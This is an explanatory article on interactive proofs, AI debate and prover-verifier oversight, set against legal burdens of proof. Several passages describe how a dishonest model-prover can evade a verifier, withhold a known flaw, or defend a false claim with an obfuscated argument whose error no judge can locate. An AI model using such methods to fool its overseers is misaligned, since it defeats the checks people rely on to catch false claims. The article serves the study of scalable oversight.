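# False acceptance and false rejection in interactive proofs and prover-verifier training, compared with legal burdens of proof

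## Provers, verifiers and the two ways of deciding wrongly

An interactive proof is an exchange of questions and answers in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover usually has more time, knowledge or computing power than the verifier, but it may be lying, so the verifier does not trust it. Theoretical computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 to find out which claims a verifier can check with this kind of help. AI safety researchers have since adopted it, because someone who checks the output of a more capable AI system is in much the same position as the verifier. Some researchers now train pairs of models, one as the prover and the other as the verifier.

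A judge or jury must similarly rule on claims by parties with a stake in the outcome, often on thin evidence. The law on burdens of proof determines in advance which party loses if doubt remains.

Both kinds of procedure can err by accepting a false claim (false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (false rejection). By definition, interactive proofs guard against these errors very unequally.

### The definitions

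*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) starts from the intuition that a method of proof should make it possible to prove a true theorem, impossible to prove a false one, and easy to check the proof. How long the prover has to work does not matter. A proof in a book can meet these requirements, but its writer has to answer every possible question in advance. A lecturer has an easier task because students can ask questions when they get lost. The 1985 model formalizes this classroom exchange. The verifier tosses coins, sends questions that may depend on the results, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects the claim. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the claim, the usual theoretical standard for "feasible", while the prover has unlimited computing power.

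László Babai proposed a closely related system in the same year, with King Arthur as verifier and the wizard Merlin as prover. In *Arthur–Merlin Games*, Babai and Moran (1988) write that Arthur recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but does not trust him. Merlin sees the results of Arthur's coin tosses, whereas the verifier in Goldwasser and her co-authors' system keeps its tosses private. The two systems turned out to be equally powerful.

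Interactive proofs are designed for a verifier that does not trust the prover. Goldreich (2008) observes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that a verifier that trusted the prover would need no proof. Neither party relies on the other to protect its interests, and the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses.

Two conditions make such an exchange a proof system. In the textbook form of Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, they are:

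- Completeness: if the claim is true, there exists a prover P such that the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then for every prover P the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The soundness error is the worst-case probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. The completeness error is the probability that it rejects a true claim when the prover is honest and able. Repeating the exchange enough times and taking the majority verdict makes both errors as small as anyone likes, so the exact fractions used to define an interactive proof are a convention.

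The difference between "there exists" in the completeness condition and "for every" in the soundness condition matters more than the fractions. Soundness covers all provers, however capable or dishonest, and even strategies nobody has thought of yet, so the verifier needs no theory of what the prover is or wants. Completeness requires only one strategy that works. The actual prover may not follow that strategy, either because it lacks the ability or because it would rather see the claim fail. The verifier may then reject a true claim even though the system meets its definition. Goldwasser and colleagues state that the emphasis is on "yes-instances", meaning that the system is designed to show that true claims are true and offers no way to show that false claims are false.

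### A game with two balls

Teachers often introduce the subject with a game in which the verifier is colour-blind. The props vary; Columbia University's class handout *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. In a common version, the prover claims that the balls differ in colour, but the verifier cannot see any difference. He holds one ball in each hand, shows them to her, then puts his hands behind his back and swaps the balls with probability one half. He shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. He accepts her claim if she answers correctly in all ten rounds.

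If the claim is true, she can see whether he swapped the balls, so she is right in all ten rounds and the completeness error is zero. If it is false, the balls are the same colour and look the same to her whether or not he swapped them. However intelligent she is and whatever method she uses, she is then right with probability 1/2 in each round. The rounds are independent, so her chance of passing all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. With twenty rounds, it would be 1 in 1,048,576.

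The verifier ends up convinced of something he still cannot see. In lecture notes from the University of Chicago, colour-blindness stands for the verifier's inability to test directly whether two graphs are non-isomorphic. A graph here is a network of points and lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can write down the relabelling. Proving that no relabelling works is harder, since it seems to require checking them all. With interaction, it takes a single question. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can only guess. The first worked example in the 1985 paper, about which numbers are squares in modular arithmetic, has the same structure.

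The figure of 1 in 1,024 holds only if the verifier swaps the balls with probability 0.5 and the prover cannot see him do it. If he swaps them with probability 0.7, a prover who sees no difference between the balls can answer "swapped" every time and pass with probability 0.7^10, about 2.8 per cent, which is nearly thirty times as often. If a mirror behind him shows her the swaps, she always passes. Babai and Moran stress that the verifier must toss the coins, and they point out that third parties may therefore find it hard to accept the result. A film of ten correct answers would not convince a viewer who suspects that the two players agreed on the swaps beforehand.

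The soundness error is the chance that a false claim passes, which is different from the chance that a claim which passed is false. If only a thousand of a million claims are true, then after ten rounds each, the thousand true claims and about 976 of the 999,000 false ones pass, so almost half of the accepted claims are false. Ten more rounds would cut the expected number of false acceptances to about one. A verifier that receives mostly false claims should therefore have a smaller soundness error than one that rarely receives them.

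False rejection enters as soon as the prover is honest but imperfect. Let her see the colours but misjudge one round in twenty, at random. Under the all-correct rule she fails four times in ten. The verifier can relax the rule, or pay for more rounds, or do both:

| Verifier accepts after | Prover who sees no difference passes | Honest prover who errs in 5% of rounds passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correct answers out of 10 | 0.10% | 59.9% |
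| at least 9 out of 10 | 1.07% | 91.4% |
| at least 17 out of 20 | 0.13% | 98.4% |

Relaxing the rule alone reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. The honest prover passes much more often, but the guesser passes eleven times as often. Doubling the number of rounds gives nearly all of the benefit with almost no increase in false acceptances, but it requires more checking time, which a weak verifier has little of.

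### When the prover says nothing

The default outcome is the verdict that follows when nobody offers anything more or the checking budget runs out. In the ball game, the default is rejection, because a prover who stays silent has not given ten correct answers.

This follows from soundness. A prover may stay silent, so a sound verifier cannot accept false claims on silence. If it also accepted every true claim on silence, it could decide every claim alone and would not need a prover. So for any class of claims the verifier cannot decide alone, it must reject some true ones when the prover is silent.

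So a rejection means "not proved", and does not show the verifier that the balls are alike. A prover who sees the colours but wants him to think them identical can answer at random, and he will reject her claim with probability 1,023/1,024. The game protects him from a prover who overstates what she can see, but not from one who hides it. If he needs to know that the balls match, he needs a different procedure in which somebody has to prove it.

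### The legal terms

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean more than one thing. The distinctions below follow *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009), which reviews how common-law and civil-law writers draw them.

The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. A party that fails to do so loses the issue as a matter of law, without the court weighing the two sides' evidence.

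The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the fact-finder (the judge or jury that decides what happened) remains unconvinced. It applies only after all the evidence is in.

The standard of proof is how convinced the fact-finder must be before the party with the burden wins. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while ordinary civil courts require only that the claim be more probable than not. Under the civil standard, the parties share the risk of error roughly equally, according to the US Supreme Court in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025).

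A contract dispute illustrates both burdens. A plaintiff who claims that a contract exists must produce some evidence of an offer and an acceptance, and must then persuade the fact-finder that both more probably than not took place. If the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted, she bears both burdens on that point. If the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, the plaintiff wins.

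In the ball game, it is natural to say that the burden is on the prover, because she wants the verdict and loses if she offers nothing. The court in *Roberts v. Crawford* said that the burden of proof, in its strict meaning, is on the party who loses the issue if that party gives no evidence. The prover also loses if she answers but leaves the verifier unconvinced, which corresponds to the burden of persuasion. The number of correct answers the verifier requires resembles a standard of proof, but only loosely, because a legal standard concerns how sure the fact-finder is about the case in hand, while the soundness error is a property of the procedure, fixed before anyone has answered a question.

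Computer scientists have themselves compared interactive proofs with legal proof. Babai and Moran wrote of proving assertions "beyond reasonable (or even utterly unreasonable) doubt". Goldreich compared interactive proof with a witness who withstands cross-examination, and considered an explicit bound on the probability of error to be an extremely strong form of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A fact-finder, like a verifier, can reject a claim without believing that it is false, because the party making it has not discharged the burden of persuasion. Lord Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, illustrates this in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023) with the *Popi M*, which sank in the Mediterranean in near-perfect weather. Her owners blamed a collision with a submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge found the submarine very improbable and the insurers'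 theory close to impossible, so he accepted the owners' explanation. The House of Lords reversed him in 1985 because he had overlooked a third option, finding that the owners had not proved their case. Leggatt describes the burden of proof as a default rule for such situations, which determines in advance which party bears the risk that the evidence will be too poor to support a finding either way.

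The verdict can take only two values. Lord Hoffmann, in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), described the law as a binary system of 0 and 1, in which the value is 0 if a party fails to discharge its burden of proof. The colour-blind verifier likewise can only accept or reject, and he rejects if he is unsure whether the balls differ.

### Who pays for a wrong verdict

Doubt does not have to count against the party making the claim. The US Department of Labor once used a "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In effect, the rule moved the burden of persuasion to whoever opposed the claim. It was at issue in the US Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

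An overseer of AI systems makes a similar choice, sometimes without noticing, by deciding what the prover has to prove. Suppose a coding model must show that a change to a program is safe, and the change is rejected if it fails. A false acceptance then harms the people who use the program, while a false rejection means the developer loses a sound piece of work or an afternoon of an engineer's time. Now suppose the model must instead show that the change is dangerous. The procedure can have the same soundness guarantee, but it now protects the developer from false alarms. If the model misses a flaw or withholds it, the change is accepted and the users are harmed. The overseer therefore needs to consider who is harmed by each kind of error, and whether that is acceptable, when choosing what the model must prove.

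## Theorems about a single prover

An overseer who has chosen what the model must prove can still accept a false claim or reject a true one. By the end of the 1980s, complexity theorists had worked out how far a system with one prover can reduce each error. A designer can rebuild any interactive proof so that it never rejects a true claim, but a system that never accepts a false one is no stronger than an ordinary written proof. This may be surprising, because soundness has to hold against every prover, which might suggest that a careful designer could eliminate false acceptance.

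### Repeating the exchange

In the version of the definition that Goldreich uses, the verifier always accepts a true claim from the right prover, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2, whatever strategy the prover uses. If the verifier runs the exchange k times and accepts only if every run succeeds, the probability that it accepts a false claim, called the soundness error, is at most 2^-k. Learning from earlier runs doesn't help the prover exceed this limit, because the bound of 1/2 already covers strategies that use that information. With forty runs, the soundness error is below one in a trillion.

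Requiring a prover to pass every one of several runs increases false rejections unless the completeness error is zero. An honest prover that fails 1 per cent of runs by chance will fail at least one of forty runs about a third of the time. If the completeness error is zero, the verifier can add as many checks as it has time for without rejecting true claims.

### Removing false rejections

Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989), in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems*, observe that the prover seems to be "responsible" for completeness and the verifier for soundness. They ask why a prover of unlimited power should ever fail to prove a true claim. It can fail because, in some systems, an unlucky sequence of the verifier's coin tosses produces questions to which even a perfect prover has no convincing answer. Their remedy lets the prover guard against unlucky tosses before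 the verifier tosses any coins.

The construction uses Babai's version of the model, in which Arthur's questions are his coin tosses. Suppose one game takes k tosses. Merlin first sends Arthur k strings of k bits each, called shifts. The two then play k copies of the game in parallel, one for each shift. Arthur tosses his coins only once, and in each copy he reverses the tosses where that copy's shift has a 1. He accepts the claim if Merlin wins at least one copy.

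A game with 20 tosses has 1,048,576 possible sequences. Suppose that Merlin loses on 1 per cent of them even though the claim is true. He needs 20 shifts such that, whatever Arthur tosses, at least one shifted sequence is a winning one. Such shifts must exist, because even random ones nearly always work. For any one sequence of tosses, the chance that all 20 random shifts lead to a losing sequence is 0.01^20. There are about a million sequences, so the chance that the shifts fail for any of them is at most about 1 in 10^34. An all-powerful Merlin can find 20 shifts that work for every sequence, and Arthur then never rejects a true claim.

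If the claim is false, Merlin now has 20 chances instead of one, and he can base his answers in one copy on how the others are going. Furer and colleagues show that this does not raise his chance of winning any single copy above the original soundness error. If it did, he could exceed that error in the original game by simulating the other 19 copies himself, which is impossible because the bound holds for every strategy. So if the original soundness error was also 1 per cent, his chance of winning at least one copy is at most 20 per cent.

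The new game eliminates false rejections but allows more false acceptances, which repetition then reduces. If Merlin must win it three times in a row, the soundness error is at most 0.8 per cent, lower than in the original game, and the completeness error is still zero. However, Merlin sends an extra message at the start of each game, and Arthur has 60 times as many answers to check.

The rebuilt system also has a practical advantage because Merlin's shifts work for every sequence of tosses, so a true claim passes even if the coins are biased or come from a poor random-number generator. Poor randomness can still weaken soundness, as in the example of the verifier who swapped the balls too often. Theorists are still extending the result. *Achieving perfect completeness for one- and two-message quantum proof systems* (Liu and Vidick, 2026) settled cases of it for quantum computers that had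 been open since the early 2000s.

The theorem removes only the false rejections caused by the verifier's random choices. It assumes that the honest prover plays perfectly, so it does not prevent the rejection of a prover who sees the colours of the balls but misjudges one round in twenty. Someone overseeing a real AI system will see far more false rejections caused by the prover's mistakes than by the verifier's random choices.

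### Why some false acceptance has to remain

NP is the class of claims that have a short written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time without tossing coins. An example is the claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, where the colouring itself is the proof. Furer and colleagues show that if a verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does, then the claims it can verify all belong to NP.

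The prover's answers and the verifier's coin tosses from any conversation in which the verifier accepted form a record that anyone can check. The checker recomputes the questions from the coins and confirms that the conversation followed the rules and ended in acceptance. Completeness guarantees that many such records exist if the claim is true, and none can exist if it is false, whatever the coins or answers. The record is therefore a written proof, and the prover could have chosen the coins itself and sent the record at the outset.

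In the ball game the same record proves nothing, because a lucky guesser can produce one even if the balls are identical. The verifier is convinced because the prover answered correctly without knowing his swaps. If the verifier had to ask a fixed list of questions, the prover could prepare her answers in advance. Goldreich concludes more generally that there is no point in interacting with a party whose moves are easy to predict.

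An overseer who requires a soundness error of exactly zero can therefore check only claims with short written proofs. Allowing an error of one in a trillion lets the overseer check a class of claims that most complexity theorists believe is much larger.

### Proving that something does not exist

That larger class is PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that these are exactly the problems with interactive proofs. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE.

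Its most useful consequence for an overseer is that negative claims have interactive proofs, such as the claim that no assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies it. A prover can show that a satisfying assignment exists by writing one down, but showing that none exists seems to require the whole truth table, which for 100 variables has about 10^30 rows. Most complexity theorists believe that such negative claims have no short written proofs in general.

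The method turns logic into arithmetic. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that nothing satisfies the formula "(x or y) and not x", although setting x to false and y to true does. We write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x. The formula becomes (x + y)(1 − x), which is positive when the formula is true and zero when it is false. The prover is now claiming that this expression sums to 0 over the four assignments, but it sums to 1. All calculations are modulo a prime, here 101.

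1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The correct answer is 1 + x − 2x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover needs values that add up to 0, so it must send some other polynomial, such as x − x².
2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, then picks x at random from the numbers 0 to 100. The false polynomial agrees with the correct one only at 1 and 100. For any other choice, the prover has committed itself to a new false claim, with one variable fewer.
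3. The same step removes y. The verifier now has two ordinary numbers to put into (x + y)(1 − x), and can work out for itself whether the prover's final value is right.

Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/101 in each round and at most about 4 per cent overall. With a prime near a billion, the overall limit falls to about four in a billion. A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds, and the verifier does not need to read its truth table.

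Shamir's extension covers formulas that mix "for every" with "there exists", and therefore all of PSPACE. A computer that can decide a question within its memory limit can also reverse its answer, so whenever a claim has an interactive proof, its denial has one too. NP probably lacks this symmetry. In principle, then, an overseer can demand a proof that a change to a program is safe, demand a proof that it is dangerous, or let the model prove whichever is true. Under the last arrangement, the overseer still needs a default outcome for changes where the model proves neither.

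### What the honest prover has to compute

All these results allow the honest prover unlimited computation, since, as Goldreich notes, the completeness condition doesn't restrict it. In the example above, a truthful prover with 100 variables would have to sum about 10^30 terms before sending its first message. If nobody can build such a prover, soundness is still useful because it also holds against weaker provers. But completeness then guarantees only that the verifier would accept a true claim from the prover nobody can build.

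Doubly-efficient interactive proofs address this by limiting both honest parties. The prover must run in polynomial time and the verifier in close to the time it takes to read the input, while soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a general construction, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses as a building block. The verifier's time grows with the length of the input plus the depth of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. It depends on the total number of steps only through their logarithm. The verifier can therefore quickly check a wide computation that many processors could share, but not a long sequential one.

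A designer can also make a system more efficient by accepting weaker soundness. Statistical soundness holds against provers with any amount of computing power, while computational soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Computer scientists call a system with only computational soundness an argument instead of a proof. Typically the prover first commits to a long string by sending a short digest of it, called a hash. The prover could later switch to a different string only by finding two strings with the same hash, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for the functions they use. The exchange can then be very short even if the computation being checked was long.

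To get this saving, an AI overseer who relies on an argument has to assume that the model cannot break the hash function. The overseer also has to take more care when using repetition to reduce error. In a proof, the verifier may run the repetitions one after another or all at once, but Goldreich warns that for arguments, running them all at once does not always reduce the error.

### When the honest prover can only take samples

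A verifier may need to limit how much evidence it examines as well as how long it computes. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers a company that wants to certify a statistic about its model, such as the share of answers that are harmful. People may have to judge each answer, so neither the company nor the auditor wants to look at many. The auditor must accept if the stated figure is close to the truth and reject if it is far off, and may do either in between.

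In a simple protocol that works, the auditor picks a random sample, the company reports its judgement of every item, and the auditor checks that the average fits the company's claim and then re-judges a few items. For a gap g, the company judges a number of items proportional to 1/g² and the auditor a number proportional to 1/g. With a gap of five percentage points, these numbers are 400 and 20, before constant factors. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on either number. They assume that the company fixes the model before the audit begins and that the two sides' judges mostly agree.

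They also prove that such a protocol must sometimes reject a true claim. Suppose a company claims that 80 per cent of the million answers in a file are correct. The company and the auditor both follow the honest protocol, and together they look at no more than 1,000 answers. If every answer in the file is wrong, soundness requires the auditor to reject at least some of the time, after they have seen only wrong answers. But another file could have exactly 800,000 correct answers, none of them among the ones they looked at. They would see the same wrong answers in that file, so the auditor would reject a true claim. To rule this out, the two must together look at a fixed share of the whole file.

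This is compatible with the 1989 theorem, whose honest prover may read everything. Proximity proofs without false rejections exist, but their honest prover reads the entire input. The unavoidable error can also be reduced without much more work. In one of the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, lowering the limit on both errors from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent raises the number of samples needed for a five-point gap from about 17,000 to about 32,000.

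### Claims that depend on an oracle

The proof of IP = PSPACE requires the claim to be written as a formula. The verifier turns the formula into a polynomial and evaluates it at points such as x = 57, which correspond to neither true nor false. Much of what an overseer wants to know cannot be written as a formula. Whether a contract is fair or an answer is harmful depends on human judgement, which theorists represent by an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect. A person can say whether a clause is acceptable, but cannot say what value that judgement takes at x = 57.

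A theorem "relativizes" if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because for almost every random oracle, some problems in PSPACE with that oracle have no interactive proof. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute for the view that only relativizing results are relevant to AI safety.

A random oracle gives an independent random answer to each new query. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, for any t, there are t-step computations with such an oracle that no verifier can check with substantially fewer than t queries of its own. The result holds even if the prover and verifier interact, soundness is only computational, and the probabilities of false acceptance and false rejection are each as high as one in three. The prover is therefore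 almost useless, because the verifier could have carried out the whole computation with about as many queries.

For example, suppose a contract of 10,000 clauses is acceptable only if a human reviewer would approve every clause, and the prover has slipped in one bad clause. A verifier who asks the reviewer to check 100 random clauses has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and would need to have 5,000 checked for an even chance. In a debate, a second prover with a reason to expose the clause could point to it. Human judgement is much less erratic than a random oracle, so the theorem does not show that every such check must fail. It does mean that a guarantee has to rest on some assumption about the reviewer's judgements or about how the verdict depends on them.

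### Verdicts that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues make one assumption of each sort. The first, which concerns the verdict, is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a report passes if at least half of its 10,000 statements are accurate, and 70 per cent are. Many judgements could then be mistaken without changing the verdict. They consider robustness a natural requirement where the oracle is a human, since people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistakes could change would mean little.

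In the protocol for the simplest case, where no oracle query depends on an earlier answer, the prover runs the whole computation and lists every query with its answer. It then proves to the verifier that the computation accepts, given a list close to this one. The verifier requests a few entries and makes those queries to the oracle itself. Finally, the prover gives a doubly-efficient proof that the queries in these entries are the ones the computation makes.

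Robustness makes the spot check effective. If the correct verdict is "reject", every list that leads to "accept" must be wrong in more than a fraction ε of its entries. For ε = 1 per cent, a simplified calculation gives a 95 per cent chance that 300 randomly chosen entries include a wrong one. Reducing the soundness error to below one in a million takes about 1,380 queries, still far fewer than 10,000.

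If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could change its list between answers. It must therefore first send checksums that fix the list, and the two parties work through the computation level by level. A more efficient version replaces part of this procedure with a hash of the list, but is sound only against provers with bounded computing power.

The second assumption is that a polynomial of low degree describes the oracle's answers. A single query is then enough, whether or not the verdict is robust. As in the logic example, a false polynomial agrees with the correct one in very few places, so a check at one random point nearly always exposes it. Chen and colleagues have in mind a database such as the web, which a standard method converts into a polynomial. The verifier must be able to get the polynomial's value at points that match no entry in the database, so somebody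 trustworthy has to compute those values.

Their table of costs, without constant and logarithmic factors, comes to this:

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of earlier answers | Statistical | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Statistical | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
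| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | n | Nearly constant |

Here n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of questions in the full computation, D its depth and d the number of levels of questions. The soundness error in the first two rows is 2^-σ. Statistical soundness requires a lot of work mainly because the term εℓD makes the verifier's running time grow with the size of the computation. Having many levels of questions also multiplies every quantity in the second row.

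The table omits a difficulty in proving true claims. The honest prover in this model can query the oracle as often as it likes, and the verifier rejects if any answer it checks differs from the oracle's. If the oracle is a human reviewer, a prover that asks all 10,000 questions uses the labour the protocol was supposed to save. A model would presumably predict the reviewer's answers instead. If it mispredicts one in a thousand, the verdict is still correct, since even ten times as many errors would not change it. But the model fails the check of 300 entries about 26 per cent of the time, and the stricter check of 1,380 about 75 per cent of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more queries.

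Robustness also excludes many claims about safety, such as the claim that a contract has no unacceptable clause or that a program has no exploitable flaw, because a single exception makes them false. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by taking the majority answer of several people. That guards against careless reviewers but does not make this kind of verdict robust. If eleven people review each of the 10,000 clauses, they give 110,000 answers, and changing six of those is enough to get one bad clause through. The verdict therefore tolerates errors in less than 0.006 per cent of the answers, so the verifier would need more than 18,000 queries, while one reviewer could check the whole contract with 10,000.

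## Theorems about two competing provers

Spot checks will probably miss one bad clause in a contract with 10,000 clauses, but a second prover who wants the contract rejected can point to it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this kind of contest to oversee AI and called it debate. Two models argue opposite sides, and a weaker judge decides who won. They proved that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE this way. Real models have limited computing power, so researchers have since looked for rules under which an honest model still wins. Its chances depend largely on which debater loses when neither can show that the other is wrong.

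### Two guarantees of the same form

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a debate by three programs. Alice argues that a claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and a verifier decides. (The 2023 paper calls the provers A and B; later papers use the names.) All three can query an oracle that stands for human judgement. The protocol has completeness c, which must be above 1/2, and soundness s, which must be below 1/2, if it meets two conditions:

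- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least c when the honest Alice faces any opponent, even one with unlimited computing time.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most s when the honest Bob faces any opponent, even one with unlimited computing time.

"Doubly efficient" means much the same as it does for a single prover, but ideally the verifier also makes only a fixed number of oracle queries, however long the computation is.

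With a single prover, completeness requires only that some prover can succeed, while soundness must hold against every prover. In a debate, both conditions require the side that is right to have a strategy that works against anything the other side might do, so the definition treats false acceptance and false rejection alike. The verifier in the ball game had no protection from a prover who hid what she could see, but in a debate the prover's opponent has a reason to reveal it.

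The drawback of this extra protection against false rejection is that a debate is sound only if Bob is honest and able, whereas a single-prover system is sound without any prover's help. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses this dependence in a proof about privacy. It merges the honest opponent and the judge into one verifier, which is sound because the opponent defeats every cheating prover. Bob does part of the checking, although the judge has no more reason to trust him than to trust Alice. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) makes the same assumption, with a verifier that trusts neither prover and relies on their rivalry. The definition guarantees nothing if both provers lie or Bob does not try.

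### One step for the verifier to check

The basic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer. Where a step calls for human judgement, she writes down the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and puts at most one question to the human judge. It accepts the claim if the step is right and rejects it if the step is wrong.

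If the claim is true and Alice is honest, every step is right, so she wins whichever step Bob names. If the claim is false, at least one step is wrong, because a computation with no wrong steps would give the right answer. Bob can find the wrong step by carrying out the computation himself. As long as people always answer a given question the same way, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both zero.

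With a random oracle and a single prover, the verifier needs about as many queries as the whole computation, but adding a competing prover reduces this to one. Each prover does roughly the work of running the computation once. Both provers predict people's answers instead of asking for them, so people only have to answer the verifier's one question.

The verifier must be able to look up single entries in Alice's record without reading all of it. This is part of what the paper calls cross-examination, which also lets the parties question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. In a slower version that works without cross-examination, Alice states the computation's state at its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until a single step remains. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

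An honest prover can lose under this protocol because of a few small errors. In the earlier example of a report with 10,000 statements, ten mispredicted judgements could not change the verdict, and a random check would usually miss them. But Bob can find one every time, and the verifier then rejects a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the provers could work with predictions that are only approximately right.

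### When Bob says nothing

During training, human raters answer the verifier's questions. Once the model is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still run the debate, but without human feedback, and they trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. Alice therefore wins if Bob is silent, whereas in the ball game a silent prover lost. Alice still has to write out her whole computation, so she keeps something like the burden of production. Bob must then raise any objection, much as a court can shift a burden between parties.

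The rate of false acceptance now depends on how often Bob misses a flaw. If he misses one in ten, one false claim in ten passes. Repeating the debate does not help if he misses the same flaws each time, as a model with a blind spot would.

The guarantee against false rejection changes too. It held against every possible Bob because somebody checked the step he named. If nobody checks, a Bob who objects to everything could block every true claim. In use, both guarantees therefore depend on training having produced a Bob who objects exactly when he should. Brown-Cohen and colleagues plan to train the two models by playing them against each other. Their theorem gives some reason for optimism, since the prover on the correct side always has the higher expected payoff.

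### Human judges who disagree

People often disagree, so a step may have no single right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the verifier asks raters about the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

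In the full protocol, Alice gives a probability at every step, and a random number then determines which way the step goes. To generate this number, she and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then add the two and drop any whole part. The result is uniformly random if either of them is honest. If Bob never objects, the last step determines the verdict.

The theorem for this protocol gives completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the verifier may reject a true claim or accept a false one up to 40 per cent of the time. Most of this error comes from the underlying computation, which may reach the wrong verdict up to a third of the time even with all the human labour it needs. The debate adds less than seven percentage points. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates would reduce both error rates to about 1 per cent.

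The number of questions depends on K, which limits how strongly people's answers affect the verdict. If the probability of each answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the verdict changes by less than K times that amount. The paper sets a precision parameter d to 150K, and the verifier samples a disputed step 192 × d² × log 100 times. The proof's inequalities imply that the logarithm is natural, so for K = 1, d is 150 and the verifier needs about 19.9 million samples to check Alice's probability to within 1/600.

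The constants are not tuned, so this is not an estimate of how many samples would be needed in practice. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would give the same assurance with a sixth as many samples, about 3.3 million. The paper also comes with a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean version has different constants, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust those.

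The theorem's main point is that the number of samples does not grow with the length of the computation. But it does grow with the square of K, which can be large. If a contract passes only when reviewers approve all 10,000 clauses, K is about 10,000 and the number of samples is about 100 million times as large as when K is 1. Noise is a problem for such a contract even without a debate. Reviewers who approve each good clause 99.99 per cent of the time would reject a flawless contract 63 per cent of the time if they read all of it.

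### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of training data. The model may reach an answer in a few steps that no human could assess, while an argument that a human could assess might be as long as the training data.

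The natural remedy is recursion. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and Alice splits that one, until a person can judge what is left. If every claim splits into ten subclaims, six levels of splitting produce a million claims at the bottom, but a single debate reaches only one. The method works if Bob knows at each level which subclaim to pick.

### A flaw that nobody can find

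Bob may not know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters arguing about physics questions could often defend a wrong answer with an argument that contained a fatal error nobody could locate. In such an obfuscated argument, only a few of a great many steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

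They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a feasible time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors apart from itself, and splits this into the subclaims that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false. If she could reliably say which, at this level and every level below it, she could factor the number. If she guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a narrow range that contains no factors, and the judge will find that the dishonest debater was right about that range.

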